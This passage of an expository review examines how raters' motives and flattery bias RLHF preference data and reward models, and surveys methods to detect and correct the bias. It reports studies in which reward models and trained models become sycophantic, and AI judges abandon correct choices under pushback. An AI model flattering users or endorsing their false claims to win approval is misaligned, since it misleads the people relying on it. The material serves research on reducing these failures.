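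The direction of the gap predicted how selecting answers by score would change them. On questions where agreement scored higher, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of drafts made the chosen answer more sycophantic, while on the remaining questions it made the chosen answer more accurate. The researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different language model, so the prediction did not simply restate the results. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

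Two features of the test make it hard to blame raters' motives. The instructions for agreeing answers forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, so those answers may have sounded more confident. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might have rewarded that tone. A small reward model may also not have learned whether muscle can turn into fat.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the strongest available, each only on questions where it scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. This partly rules out ignorance as the reason a model favours a wrong answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. The 63% came from an older model and probably reflects confusion as much as agreement, since that model favoured the user's answer only 60%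 of the time when the user was right. A newer model from AllenAI shows agreement more clearly, favouring the user's answer 58% of the time when the user was wrong and almost always when the user was right.

A reward model can also exaggerate a tendency in its data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more sycophantic, vaguer, heavier with jargon or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. On average, these features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive correlation with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36). In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer had jargon, raters had chosen it 54% of the time. That may have been reasonable if those answers were also more expert. But the reward models favoured jargon much more often than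 people did, even in the rewritten answers, where it added nothing.

Sycophancy was an exception in that study. The reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, roughly half the time. If sycophancy increases during RLHF, the increase may therefore come mainly from the final training step.

### What swapped labels do

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted real ratings to see how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, then trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. Both were tested on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels.

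Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The reward signal, the average gap in score between the winner and the loser, weakened much faster. It halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

These results are roughly what the formula predicts. Swapping 10% of labels has the same average effect as having coin flippers supply 20% of the ratings, because a coin flipper picks the same answer as a careful rater would half the time. In a close comparison, the gap should halve when 25% of labels are swapped. When one answer wins 90% of the time, the gap should halve at about 19%. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it barely changes as the gaps shrink.

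A developer who checks only accuracy would therefore miss much of the weakening. Wu found that best-of-N selection improved answers less as the share of swapped labels grew, and did not improve them at all at 50%, when the labels carried no information. Yet the damaged reward model's scores for the answers it chose kept rising as it chose from more drafts. Its ranking also came to depend partly on length, though the labels did not favor long answers.

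Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping labels on the comparisons with the widest score gaps left the signal largely intact. Swapping them on the comparisons with the narrowest gaps nearly eliminated the signal in both models, and the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs. Wu attributes this to close comparisons contributing most to what a reward model learns.

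Wrong-kind motives change the winner mainly in close calls. A motive worth 1.0 can reverse the majority's choice only if the better answer leads by less than 1.0 in merit. If the better answer leads by 3, the same motive only lowers its share of votes from 95% to 88%. A bonus or a compliment could therefore change the winner in the same comparisons where Wu found corruption most harmful.

If f never exceeds 1, a bias of 1.0 can make an answer score highest only if its merit is within 1.0 of the best. But merit here is measured in raters' votes, and a fault that loses an answer only a few votes, such as a missing notice period, may do the tenant a great deal of harm. Training may also produce answers with far more of the pleasing feature than any that raters saw, and then the limit no longer holds.

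Wu's swaps favoured no particular kind of answer, so the experiment measures the effect of lost information more than that of a shared motive. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, and used two reward models that were smaller than those many developers use. The larger one withstood more swapping, so a much larger model might withstand even more.

### Motives that do no damage

A motive, however strong, has no effect on the scores if it does not vary with the outputs compared, because f(A) − f(B) in the formula is then zero. A wage that is the same whichever answer the rater picks cancels out, though it may still tempt her to click without reading. A compliment that opens both answers, or a good mood that makes her like both a little more, also cancels out. Shapira and colleagues make the corresponding point about reward models. Because these models' scores have meaning only relative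 to one another, adding the same amount to every answer's score changes neither the choices nor the trained model.

Other motives favour one output over the other but have no consistent connection with any feature of the outputs. Suppose the developer places the two answers at random, and a rater always adds 1.0 to the score of the one on the left. The correcting answer then wins 80% of the time on the left and 35% on the right, an average of 58%, and its lead in score falls from 0.40 to 0.32. Like coin flipping, the habit weakens the signal without reversing it. The result is the same if half the raters like agreement enough to add 1.0 to an agreeing answer's score and the other half dislike it enough to subtract 1.0.

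A motive can also happen to favor the better answer. If the tenant had been in the right, and the agreeing answer had been better by 0.4, the motive would have raised its lead to 1.4. At β = 2, the model would take her side 94% of the time instead of 69%, and she would be better served. But later users who are in the wrong would be harmed if the reward model cannot distinguish them from users who are in the right and adds the same 1.0 for taking either one's side.

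## Whether the motive behind a rating can be detected

A developer who sees only the gap between two answers' ratings can't tell how much of it is due to merit. In the tenant's quarrel with her flatmate, the answer that took her side led by 0.6. It was worse by 0.4 on merit, but raters' liking for such answers added 1.0. The same lead fits equally well with unbiased raters and an answer that is better by 0.6, or with a bias of 2.0 and an answer that is worse by 1.4.

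More ratings can determine an answer's total appeal to raters, but not how much of it comes from merit and how much from motive. Suppose each answer has a merit m and raters add b for each unit of a pleasing feature f. Raising b by any amount k and lowering each answer's merit by k × f leaves the total for every answer unchanged, so the new explanation predicts exactly the same choices as the old one.

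Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that we can't infer what people want from their behaviour alone, because many combinations of wants and ways of pursuing them lead to the same behaviour. A rater who always picks the flattering answer may want good answers and be easily fooled, or she may want flattery and be good at finding it. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter either. For ratings, the simplest explanation is often that raters picked the better answer, which assumes that they approved for the right reasons.

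Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show how completely a constant bias can hide. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that each succeed at some fixed rate μ. She recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v, so an option seems to her to succeed at the rate

uμ + v(1 − μ)

If a user recognises every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes, an option that works half the time seems to her to work 70% of the time. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options are better. In simulations of up to 800 choices per user, no tested method for identifying biased users from their choices did better than guessing.

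To separate merit from motive, a developer needs either ratings of the same answers under different motives or some answers whose merit she already knows, as with golden questions. Merit can't explain a difference between ratings of the same answers, and known merit lets her measure how far the ratings depart from it. Wu found that statistical tests could detect swapped labels even when only 10% were wrong, but the tests required training several reward models or having one known to be clean. A developer whose raters have always worked under the same bonus may have no clean ratings to compare with.

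### Asking the rater

The easiest way to learn more about a rater's motive is to ask her. A rater motivated by a bonus probably knows it, but she has good reason not to say so. One who enjoyed a compliment has less to hide but may not know that it affected her rating.

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report such influences. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes and may not realise that something affected their response. In one experiment, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Instead, they cited differences between the stockings that did not exist.

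Wu tested something similar with AI outputs, using a method psychologists had developed to study "choice blindness", people's failure to notice that someone has switched what they chose. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which was often cited but seldom built on experimentally. In the team's original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the switches.

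Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, who each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For four of each person's 20 choices, the page showed the answer that the person had rejected.

Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One of them had chosen an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

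Raters' explanations still have some value. Only 42 of the 200, about a fifth, drew on the swapped text and so were invented, as the one about Lucifer was. Another 69, about a third, fitted the answer that the participant had really chosen and so reflected a real memory of that choice, even though the participant had not reported a swap. A further 71 were too vague to match with either answer ("Good response. I like it").

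Some participants also seem to have noticed swaps without reporting them immediately. Eleven reported a swap at the time, and nine more described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Those nine may have realized it late, or they may have been reluctant to tell a researcher that the website had made a mistake. Wu rules out the second explanation based on earlier research into choice blindness, but this experiment did not test it.

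Other features of the experiment probably made swaps easier to miss. The page showed only one answer, whereas professional rating tools often keep both in view. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many probably had no strong preference. Wu used language models to classify the explanations, although people checked the results.

Wu's experiment shows that people will defend a choice they did not make, which suggests that a plausible reason is weak evidence of what produced a rating. But Wu did not give anyone a motive, so the experiment does not show how often a flattered or bribed rater would misreport hers. The stockings experiment comes closer, because position did influence the choices, but the stockings were identical, so people had no true difference to report.

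*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also disputes the older evidence, calling Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and arguing that their data may reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted. In the five studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people chose between options such as homes to rent and then reported how they had decided. The researchers inferred each person's method from her choices and compared it with her report. People's reports were more accurate than informed observers' guesses, and the researchers conclude that people often know how they made such choices.

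These findings are compatible. Someone may know that she cares more about rent than about floor space without knowing that she prefers whichever option is on the right. A rater can probably tell a developer that she likes short summaries, but she is less likely to know that a compliment swayed her, since Cheng and colleagues' participants did not seem to notice flattery.

Survey researchers use a technique called the list experiment to detect motives that people know about but hide. A developer could give half the raters three harmless statements, such as "I rate in the evenings", and ask how many are true of them, but not which. The other half would see the same three plus "I have picked an answer I thought was worse because of the bonus". If the averages are 1.4 and 1.7, about 30% of raters have done so. No individual has to admit anything, but the developer also does not learn which raters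 did it.

### Checking raters against themselves

Another option is to see whether raters give the same verdict twice. Ghafouri and colleagues use consistency to sort responses into four types:

- **Non-attitudes:** the rater has no view and answers anyway.
- **Constructed preferences:** she forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out, and might form another one next time.
- **Measurement artifacts:** the response reflects a fault in the task, such as a confusing scale, or a rater who did not read carefully.
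- **Genuine preferences:** she has a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one.

In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' replies out of 100, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

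The sorting depends on the researchers' judgement. For instance, they asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so they unsurprisingly classified every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

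The researchers' appendix supports smaller effects from removing inconsistent raters than their headline figures, which have 18.6% of majority verdicts flipping and average ratings moving by 13.2 points. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who judged prompts more harmful, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about half as much. In simulated panels of five raters, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to add these together, in which case removing inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts.

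The inconsistency measure behind these figures compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. It doesn't test whether people give the same prompt the same rating twice. Someone who gives every prompt about child harm the top score counts as consistent, while someone who distinguishes mild cases from severe ones may not. This could partly explain why the consistent raters looked harsher.

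Showing raters the same item twice is simple. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats catch arbitrary answers, but a rater with a steady motive, like one following a lazy rule, answers the same way both times and can even look more reliable.

Suppose a rater repeatedly compares an answer that corrects the user with one that agrees with the user, and picks the correcting answer 60% of the time. If her choices are independent, she gives the same verdict twice only 52% of the time. If a bonus for picking the agreeing answer adds 3.0 to the log-odds that she picks it, she picks it 93% of the time and gives the same verdict twice 87% of the time. A developer who kept the most consistent raters would be more likely to keep her with the bonus than without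 it. Flattery has the same effect if the compliment is still there on the second showing and still pleases her.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a valid rating must be consistent, but that consistency is not enough. Their example is a rater who always applies her own odd interpretation of "helpful". Repeating an item can reveal a rater's motive only if the repeat changes the feature she is responding to. If the developer swaps the positions of the two answers, a rater who always clicks on the left will contradict herself, but a rater who always chooses the answer with a compliment will not.

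### Checking raters against each other

Agreement between raters reassures and misleads developers in much the same way that consistency does. Two raters who both respond to the bonus above agree 87% of the time, up from 52% without it. Agreement can fall at first, because when about a fifth of the raters respond to the bonus, votes split evenly between the two answers and any two raters agree only half the time. It then rises as more raters respond. A manager who watched only the agreement rate might conclude that training had made the team more careful.

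Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe how this misleads quality control. An annotator prefers the longer of two answers, although it is worse, and two other judges approve the label. If each judge is right 80% of the time and they err independently, two approvals raise the probability that a label is correct from 50% to 94%, and five raise it to 99.9%. But if every judge likes long answers and would have approved the label whether or not it was correct, the approvals leave the probability at 50%. The researchers prove that a method that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

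Their own method considers both explanations, that the label is correct and that the judges share a bias. If more checks of the same kind cannot distinguish them, it can request a fresh label or send the case to an arbitrator. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by 4.65% on average, compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately. But the guarantee that it makes the best choices assumes that the developer already knows how biased and unbiased judges respond, which a developer trying to detect a bonus's influence does not yet know. A fresh label also does not help if it comes from someone with the same bonus.

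Statistical methods can also look for several influences behind a panel's scores. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) do this for panels of AI judges in *CARE*, assuming that quality is whatever the judges' scores most have in common. That is reasonable when each judge has different quirks. But when one agency pays all its raters the same bonus, the bonus's effect may be what their ratings most have in common, and the method would label that effect as quality. They suggest checking the results against a small set of examples rated by people, but if the same bonus influenced those people, the check would confirm the mistake.

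Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that agreement between judges cannot by itself show which shared influence on their scores is quality. For example, suppose one judge responds only to quality and another only to length, and that the two features vary independently and by the same amount. If the judges swapped roles, the scores would have the same statistical pattern, so no number of further answers would reveal which judge responds to quality.

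### Changing the motive and keeping the answers

Shin and Sala rewrite answers to change a feature such as length or formatting but keep the content, then have the same AI judges score both versions. Subtracting one score from the other cancels out quality and leaves the judges' sensitivity to the rewritten feature. They then give less weight to scores that respond to that feature. This method beat every rival they tested on 11 of 12 datasets. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the adjusted panel matched people's votes 64.6% of the time, against 59.6% for the best rival and 51.7% for a simple majority.

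People's votes were the standard of success there, so a panel that no longer favored length would look worse if the voters favored it. The method detects what judges respond to, but someone still has to decide in advance that length does not matter.

With human raters, a developer can vary the incentive and leave the answers untouched. This tests a counterfactual, namely what the raters would have chosen if they had not had the motive. For a bonus that rewards agreement, the experiment might go as follows:

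1. Choose a set of answer pairs, and assign raters at random to two groups that see the same pairs and the same instructions.
2. Pay one group the bonus, and pay the other a flat sum equal to what the bonus pays on average, so that neither group is better paid.
3. For each pair, subtract the flat-pay group's log-odds from the bonus group's.

If 65% of the bonus group and 40% of the other group pick the answer that takes the tenant's side, the log-odds are about 0.6 and −0.4. The difference, about 1.0, is the strength of the motive. The developer can measure it without knowing which answer is better, because the merit of the answers is the same in both groups.

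About 60 independent ratings per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a large shift, such as from 40% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53%, like the one Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagined strain causing, would take about 4,350 ratings per group, and more if raters in the same office influence one another. Pooling many pairs helps only if the developer can say in advance which answer in each pair the motive should favour.

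The experiment shows that the bonus changes ratings, but not that it makes them worse. Raters offered a bonus may read more carefully, in which case their choices would be a better guide to merit than the flat-pay group's. Golden questions, which have known answers, can help test this. If the bonus improves accuracy on them but also makes raters favour rhyming verse when two poems are equally good, it is probably encouraging both care and conformity.

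Each motive needs its own version of the experiment, and each version leaves something in place:

| Motive | What the developer varies | What she cannot easily remove |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Hourly pay or a fee per comparison | Raters' need for the wage |
| Flattery | The same answer with and without the compliment | A liking for flattery woven into the advice itself |
| Social pressure | Whether the team leader can see the ratings | What raters already know of her taste |
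| Bonus for agreeing | The bonus or an equal flat sum | Habits from earlier bonuses |

Flattery is the difficult case because removing a compliment changes the answer. The developer then has to assume that the two versions are equally good, which is safer for a lease summary than for a reply to a frightened person.

A motive that affects both groups equally doesn't show up in the comparison, so finding no difference doesn't mean that the ratings are unaffected by such motives. If everyone in the agency picks safe answers for fear of losing her job, taking away one bonus will not reveal that. The effect of a past motive can also persist. If a bonus has given a rater a lasting taste for rhyming verse, comparing her ratings before and after the bonus ends would miss the effect, and the developer would need to compare her with raters who had never had the bonus.

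If a developer cannot remove a motive, she may be able to vary its strength. Suppose the popular answer's lead is 0.5 larger with a 10-cent bonus than with a 5-cent bonus, and another 0.5 larger with a 15-cent bonus. If the effect grows steadily, the first 5 cents also added 0.5, and the developer can subtract that amount from the lead measured with the 5-cent bonus. But the data don't show whether raters respond to the first 5 cents as they do to the next 10. Economists make a similar assumption about what happens outside the tested range when they use hints to bound participants' eagerness to please.

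Biechy and colleagues show that even intervention can fail to reveal a user's bias. In their simulations, an observer made a user's chosen option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gave up on it, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about what she already believes in, kept choosing it. This reliably distinguished the two within 16 to 27 rounds. But the test cannot detect the bias of a user who overlooks a fixed share of successes and recognises every failure, because forced failures look the same to her as to an unbiased user. The researchers note that so many forced failures would drive away real users. They call for a strict ban on fabricating outcomes, and want tests to use only consenting people, low stakes and verifiable counter-evidence.

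Ordinary changes at work can sometimes replace an experiment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for jumps in ratings when a company revises its guidelines or an agency changes its policies, and for drift during a shift. Developers often have the timestamps they would need, but they don't always have raters' identities, and they seldom have records of workload or of the upsetting material raters have seen. A jump is hard to interpret if the model or the mix of topics changed in the same week. Having raters judge some old pairs again after the change would help, since the model responses would be the same on both dates.

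### A population, a rater and a single rating

These experiments measure a motive's effect on a group. Suppose again that 65 of 100 raters pick the agreeing answer with a bonus and 40 of 100 comparable raters pick it without one. If the bonus never pushes anyone away from that answer, 25 of the 65 (38%) picked it because of the bonus. The developer cannot tell which 25, because all 65 made the same click and nobody can observe what a particular rater would have done at that moment under the other pay scheme.

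Even the 38% assumes that the bonus pushes raters in only one direction. Some raters might resent the bonus and vote against the agreeing answer. In the extreme case, all 60 who would have rejected that answer switch to it, and 35 of the 40 who would have picked it switch away. The totals are still 65 and 40, but the bonus now explains 60 of the 65 votes, or 92%. The developer cannot determine from the experiment alone where the true share lies between 38% and 92%.

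It is easier to estimate how much a bonus affects a rater's judgments overall than to identify the cause of any one rating. If she judges 50 close comparisons with the bonus and 50 similar ones without it, the estimate of its effect on her has a standard error of about 0.4. An effect of 1.0 would usually be detectable, but an effect of 0.12 would be too small to detect. She would also notice the change in pay, and might behave differently if she guessed its purpose.

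Some checks on a whole workforce take almost no effort. If software places answers at random, the one on the left should win about half the time. A win rate of 54% over many thousands of comparisons shows that position influences raters, because random placement rules out merit as the explanation. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) discusses such checks as tests of "discriminant validity", meaning that annotations are not too closely related to things they are not meant to capture. The practitioners interviewed for the paper did not report making such checks.

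Occasionally there is evidence that a single rating was given for the wrong reasons. If a rater clicks two seconds after two long answers appear, she cannot have read them, so her rating is not a judgment of their quality, whatever her motive. A message in which a rater tells a colleague that she picked an answer for the bonus would also be good evidence. But a rater who spent five minutes on the lease summary, enjoyed its compliment and gave a sensible reason for her choice leaves the same record as a rater who ignored the compliment.

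## Whether wrong-kind approval can be filtered out

A developer that cannot tell which ratings a compliment swayed may still be able to limit the damage. It can discard some raters, correct the reward model's scores, collect ratings under better conditions or use AI judges instead of people. Each remedy relies on information that is not in the ratings, such as which of two models is better or which of users' claims are false.

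### Testing users with two unequal models

When a chatbot shows a user two answers to compare, both usually come from the same model. *Users as Annotators* proposes taking one from a stronger model, A, and the other from a weaker model, B. An attentive user should pick A's answers more often, while someone who clicks at random should pick each model's answers half the time.

If η is the share of comparisons to which a user pays attention, she picks A with probability

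1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often fully attentive people prefer A. If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks A in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a coin flipper in about 25. An algorithm alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across all users and estimating each user's own, until the estimates settle. It uses only the choices, not the questions or the answers.

The choices alone are not enough to estimate μ, however. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 60%, or attentive to only a fifth of her comparisons if μ is 100%. The researchers suggest having experts judge a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ.

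They tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. Careful choices came from a reward model and careless ones from coin flips. When a fifth of the users were mostly careless, training on the 80% who seemed most attentive produced a model that beat the original 67% of the time, against 63% for training on everyone. On a second set of prompts, the figures were 73% and 67%. When both answers came from the same model, μ was 50% and filtering did not help.

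These simulated users were careless but never biased, and a bias could mislead the test in either direction. Suppose μ is 74%, and a compliment adds 1.0 to the log-odds that a user picks the answer containing it. If only B pays compliments, she picks A about 51% of the time, so the filter removes her because she seems to choose at random. If only A pays compliments, she picks A 89% of the time and seems exceptionally attentive. A developer could pair a plain strong model with a flattering weak one to filter out such users, but it would have to suspect flattery first.

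The researchers also suggest rewarding attentive users with credit points or badges. A user who worked out how to earn them would have a reason to guess which answer came from the stronger model, regardless of her own opinion of the answers.

Discarding raters cannot filter out wrong-kind approval if the remaining raters share the motive behind it. For example, if every rater has a 65% chance of picking the answer that sides with a tenant in a quarrel with her flatmate, then on average 65% of the remaining raters will pick it, however many the developer removes.

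### A penalty for agreement

Instead of removing raters, a developer can adjust the scores. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false claim. They choose λ so that training does not make such answers more common than they were before it. Since training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score) before rescaling, the derivation takes three steps:

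1. Let m¹ be the average of e^(β × score) over the agreeing answers that the model gave before training, and m⁰ the same average over its correcting answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m¹/m⁰.
2. Subtracting λ from the agreeing answers' scores multiplies those odds by a further e^(−βλ).
3. The odds therefore stay where they started if λ = (1/β) × ln(m¹/m⁰).

If m¹ is smaller than m⁰, training already makes agreement rarer, so the penalty is zero. Of all the ways to keep agreement from rising, this penalty gives the model closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. It changes the balance between agreeing and correcting answers but not the relative odds within each group.

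In the tenant's case, the agreeing answer leads by 0.6 and β is 2, so m¹/m⁰ is e^1.2 and λ is 0.6. The penalty cancels the lead, so the model takes her side 50% of the time, as it did before training, instead of the 77% it would without the penalty.

But she was mostly in the wrong, and clean ratings would have brought that figure down to 31%. The motive added 1.0 to the agreeing answer. The penalty removes only 0.6 of that because it cancels the answer's overall lead, not the bias. If only 20% of raters had the motive, the correcting answer would still lead by 0.20 and the penalty would be zero, but the bias would have raised agreement after training from 31% to 40%.

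The right penalty also depends on how strong the training is. In the earlier example, which mixed mildly agreeable answers with a few fawning ones, it is zero for very gentle training but about 0.35 at β = 2.

To apply the penalty, a developer has to know which prompts contain a false claim, which in the tenant's case means knowing who was right about the quarrel. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that an answer can endorse a view through selective framing, and that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors. They have not tested their own correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the scores reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

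A developer that knew the strength of the motive could do better. If experiments showed that a bonus adds 1.0 to agreeing answers, the developer could subtract 1.0 from all of them, whether or not the user was right. The model would then take the tenant's side 31% of the time when she was in the wrong and 69% when she was in the right, as the merits warrant. This works only if the bonus adds the same amount whether the user is right or wrong.

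### Reward models that disregard a feature

Some researchers train the reward model to ignore a feature they consider irrelevant. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) penalise the model during training when its scores for answers with the feature are distributed differently from its scores for answers without it. In a second version, they make this comparison separately within preferred answers and within rejected answers, so that a real difference in quality between the two groups is not mistaken for an effect of the feature.

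To test this, they biased the data by opening 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing answers with "Yes, you are right." After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled answers to 92.7% of the test prompts. The first version of the correction reduced this to 62.6%, and the second to 19.8%.

The users in this experiment had suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The result shows that a reward model can learn to disregard a stock phrase, which is easier than telling deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. The correction can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, the second version raised accuracy on restaurant reviews to over 97% but lowered it on film reviews from about 74% to about 59%.

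Fein and colleagues correct reward models that are already trained. They measure the average difference in a model's internal state between long and short answers, and remove it from the model's processing of every answer. In an older reward model, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Similar corrections for the position of an answer and for expressions of uncertainty also worked, and average accuracy on a standard test fell by less than one percentage point.

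Fein and colleagues could not use the same technique to reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other problem. Users are often right, so a reward model's signal for agreement probably overlaps with its signal for correctness.

These methods require the developer to name the feature in advance. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by splitting the reward model's representation of an answer into two parts, only the first of which determines the score. Training pushes everything that helps predict raters' choices out of the second part, leaving it with features that merely accompany good answers. They report that the scores depend less on length and sycophancy.

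This method should help when a feature happens to occur alongside what raters like. But if raters choose answers because of the compliments, a wrong-kind reason, then compliments do help predict their choices, and the method would tend to keep them in the score. Wang and colleagues can remove such a feature because they decide themselves that it is irrelevant, rather than inferring this from the data.

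*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) starts instead with the qualities that make an answer good. A language model rewrites answers to change mainly one quality, such as whether a lease summary includes the notice period, and the better version is labeled the winner. To teach the reward model what to ignore, the method also pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels the result a tie. The developer has to know which qualities make an answer good but doesn't have to foresee the bias.

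### Collecting ratings under other conditions

A developer that has not yet collected its ratings can try to keep some motives from influencing them. Dropping a bonus for agreeing with other raters may make raters less careful, but it can still be worthwhile, because carelessness only shrinks the better answer's lead, while a shared bias can reverse it.

A project could also use raters who did not write the prompts, which should reduce sycophancy if Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise think that the way ratings are collected partly explains why Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims and Community Alignment's annotators did not. They suggest that people voting on answers to their own questions may pick the ones they like, while Community Alignment may have prompted its annotators to think about values.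 However, a rater who did not write the prompt knows less about the tenant's quarrel than the tenant does.

Hiding who wrote each answer prevents loyalty to a colleague or a company from affecting the choice, and hiding who gave each rating protects raters from an annoyed team leader. Neither does much about flattery, because the compliment is in the text. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred flattering replies regardless of who they thought had written them.

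Narrower questions leave less room for irrelevant motives. A tenant asked which of two lease summaries they prefer may reward the one that compliments them, but the compliment has no bearing if they are asked which summary gives the correct notice period. The developer then has to decide which questions to ask and how much weight to give each. That is feasible for a lease summary, but it is hard to see what the questions would be for a poem.

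Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend checking how often users in the data are right and rebalancing the comparisons. In the earlier example, accurate raters chose agreement 80 times in 100 because the user was right that often. If each of the other 20 comparisons counted four times, agreement would make up half the weighted total, and a reward model that couldn't check the claims would no longer favour it. This would correct a bias that arises even when raters are accurate, but someone has to work out which users were right.

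### AI judges

An AI judge isn't paid and has no team leader to please, but it can still change its choice under pressure. Wu had fifteen language models compare 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explain their choices, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure excludes two models that received a different message because of a coding error.

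Wu also calmly told the models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, much as in the experiment with people. Nine of the fifteen models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, whereas people had missed 91% of the swaps. But some models seem to have relied on seeing their earlier explanation. When the conversation contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

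Nobody normally argues with an AI judge used in training, so 91% is not an estimate of how often such judges are wrong. Some of the pairs were probably close calls, where reconsidering might be reasonable. All fifteen models also date from 2025 or earlier. The result is most worrying if a forceful user message has the same effect on a judge as Wu's objection did, which the experiment did not test.

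The scoring guide, or rubric, that a judge follows can also reward agreement. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training runs, rubrics that stressed supportive values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that stressed the opposite values. A neutral rubric fell about 2 points below the first group and 1 point above the second. Supportiveness had the largest effect, almost 6 points. Its rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The developer can at least read and rewrite a bad description of merit like this one.

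Good instructions may not be enough to filter out wrong-kind approval. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three open models rank answers according to Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The models also scored each answer on 89 behaviours, and the researchers calculated how much weight each behaviour carried in the rankings. For one of the three models, Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive.

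To score sycophancy, the grader compares the original answer with fresh answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. If the verdict stays the same, the agreement was probably sincere. The grader can therefore detect deference to the user without knowing whether the user is right, whereas Shapira and colleagues' penalty requires that knowledge.

Gaebler and colleagues then penalised sycophancy and used the new scores to select answers for further training. The trained models' ratings of a poem or a mathematical solution depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The improvement extended to arguments, which the training had not included. Some dependence remained, partly because the grading was imprecise. The method cannot control behaviours that the list omits, and training may push a model towards them.

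A limited list can also be an advantage. When the researchers altered preference data to favour stereotypical job recommendations, ordinary reward models passed the bias on, but rewards built from the list hardly changed. The list has an item for whether people are treated differently by gender but none for which gender is favoured, so the reward could hardly learn the stereotype.

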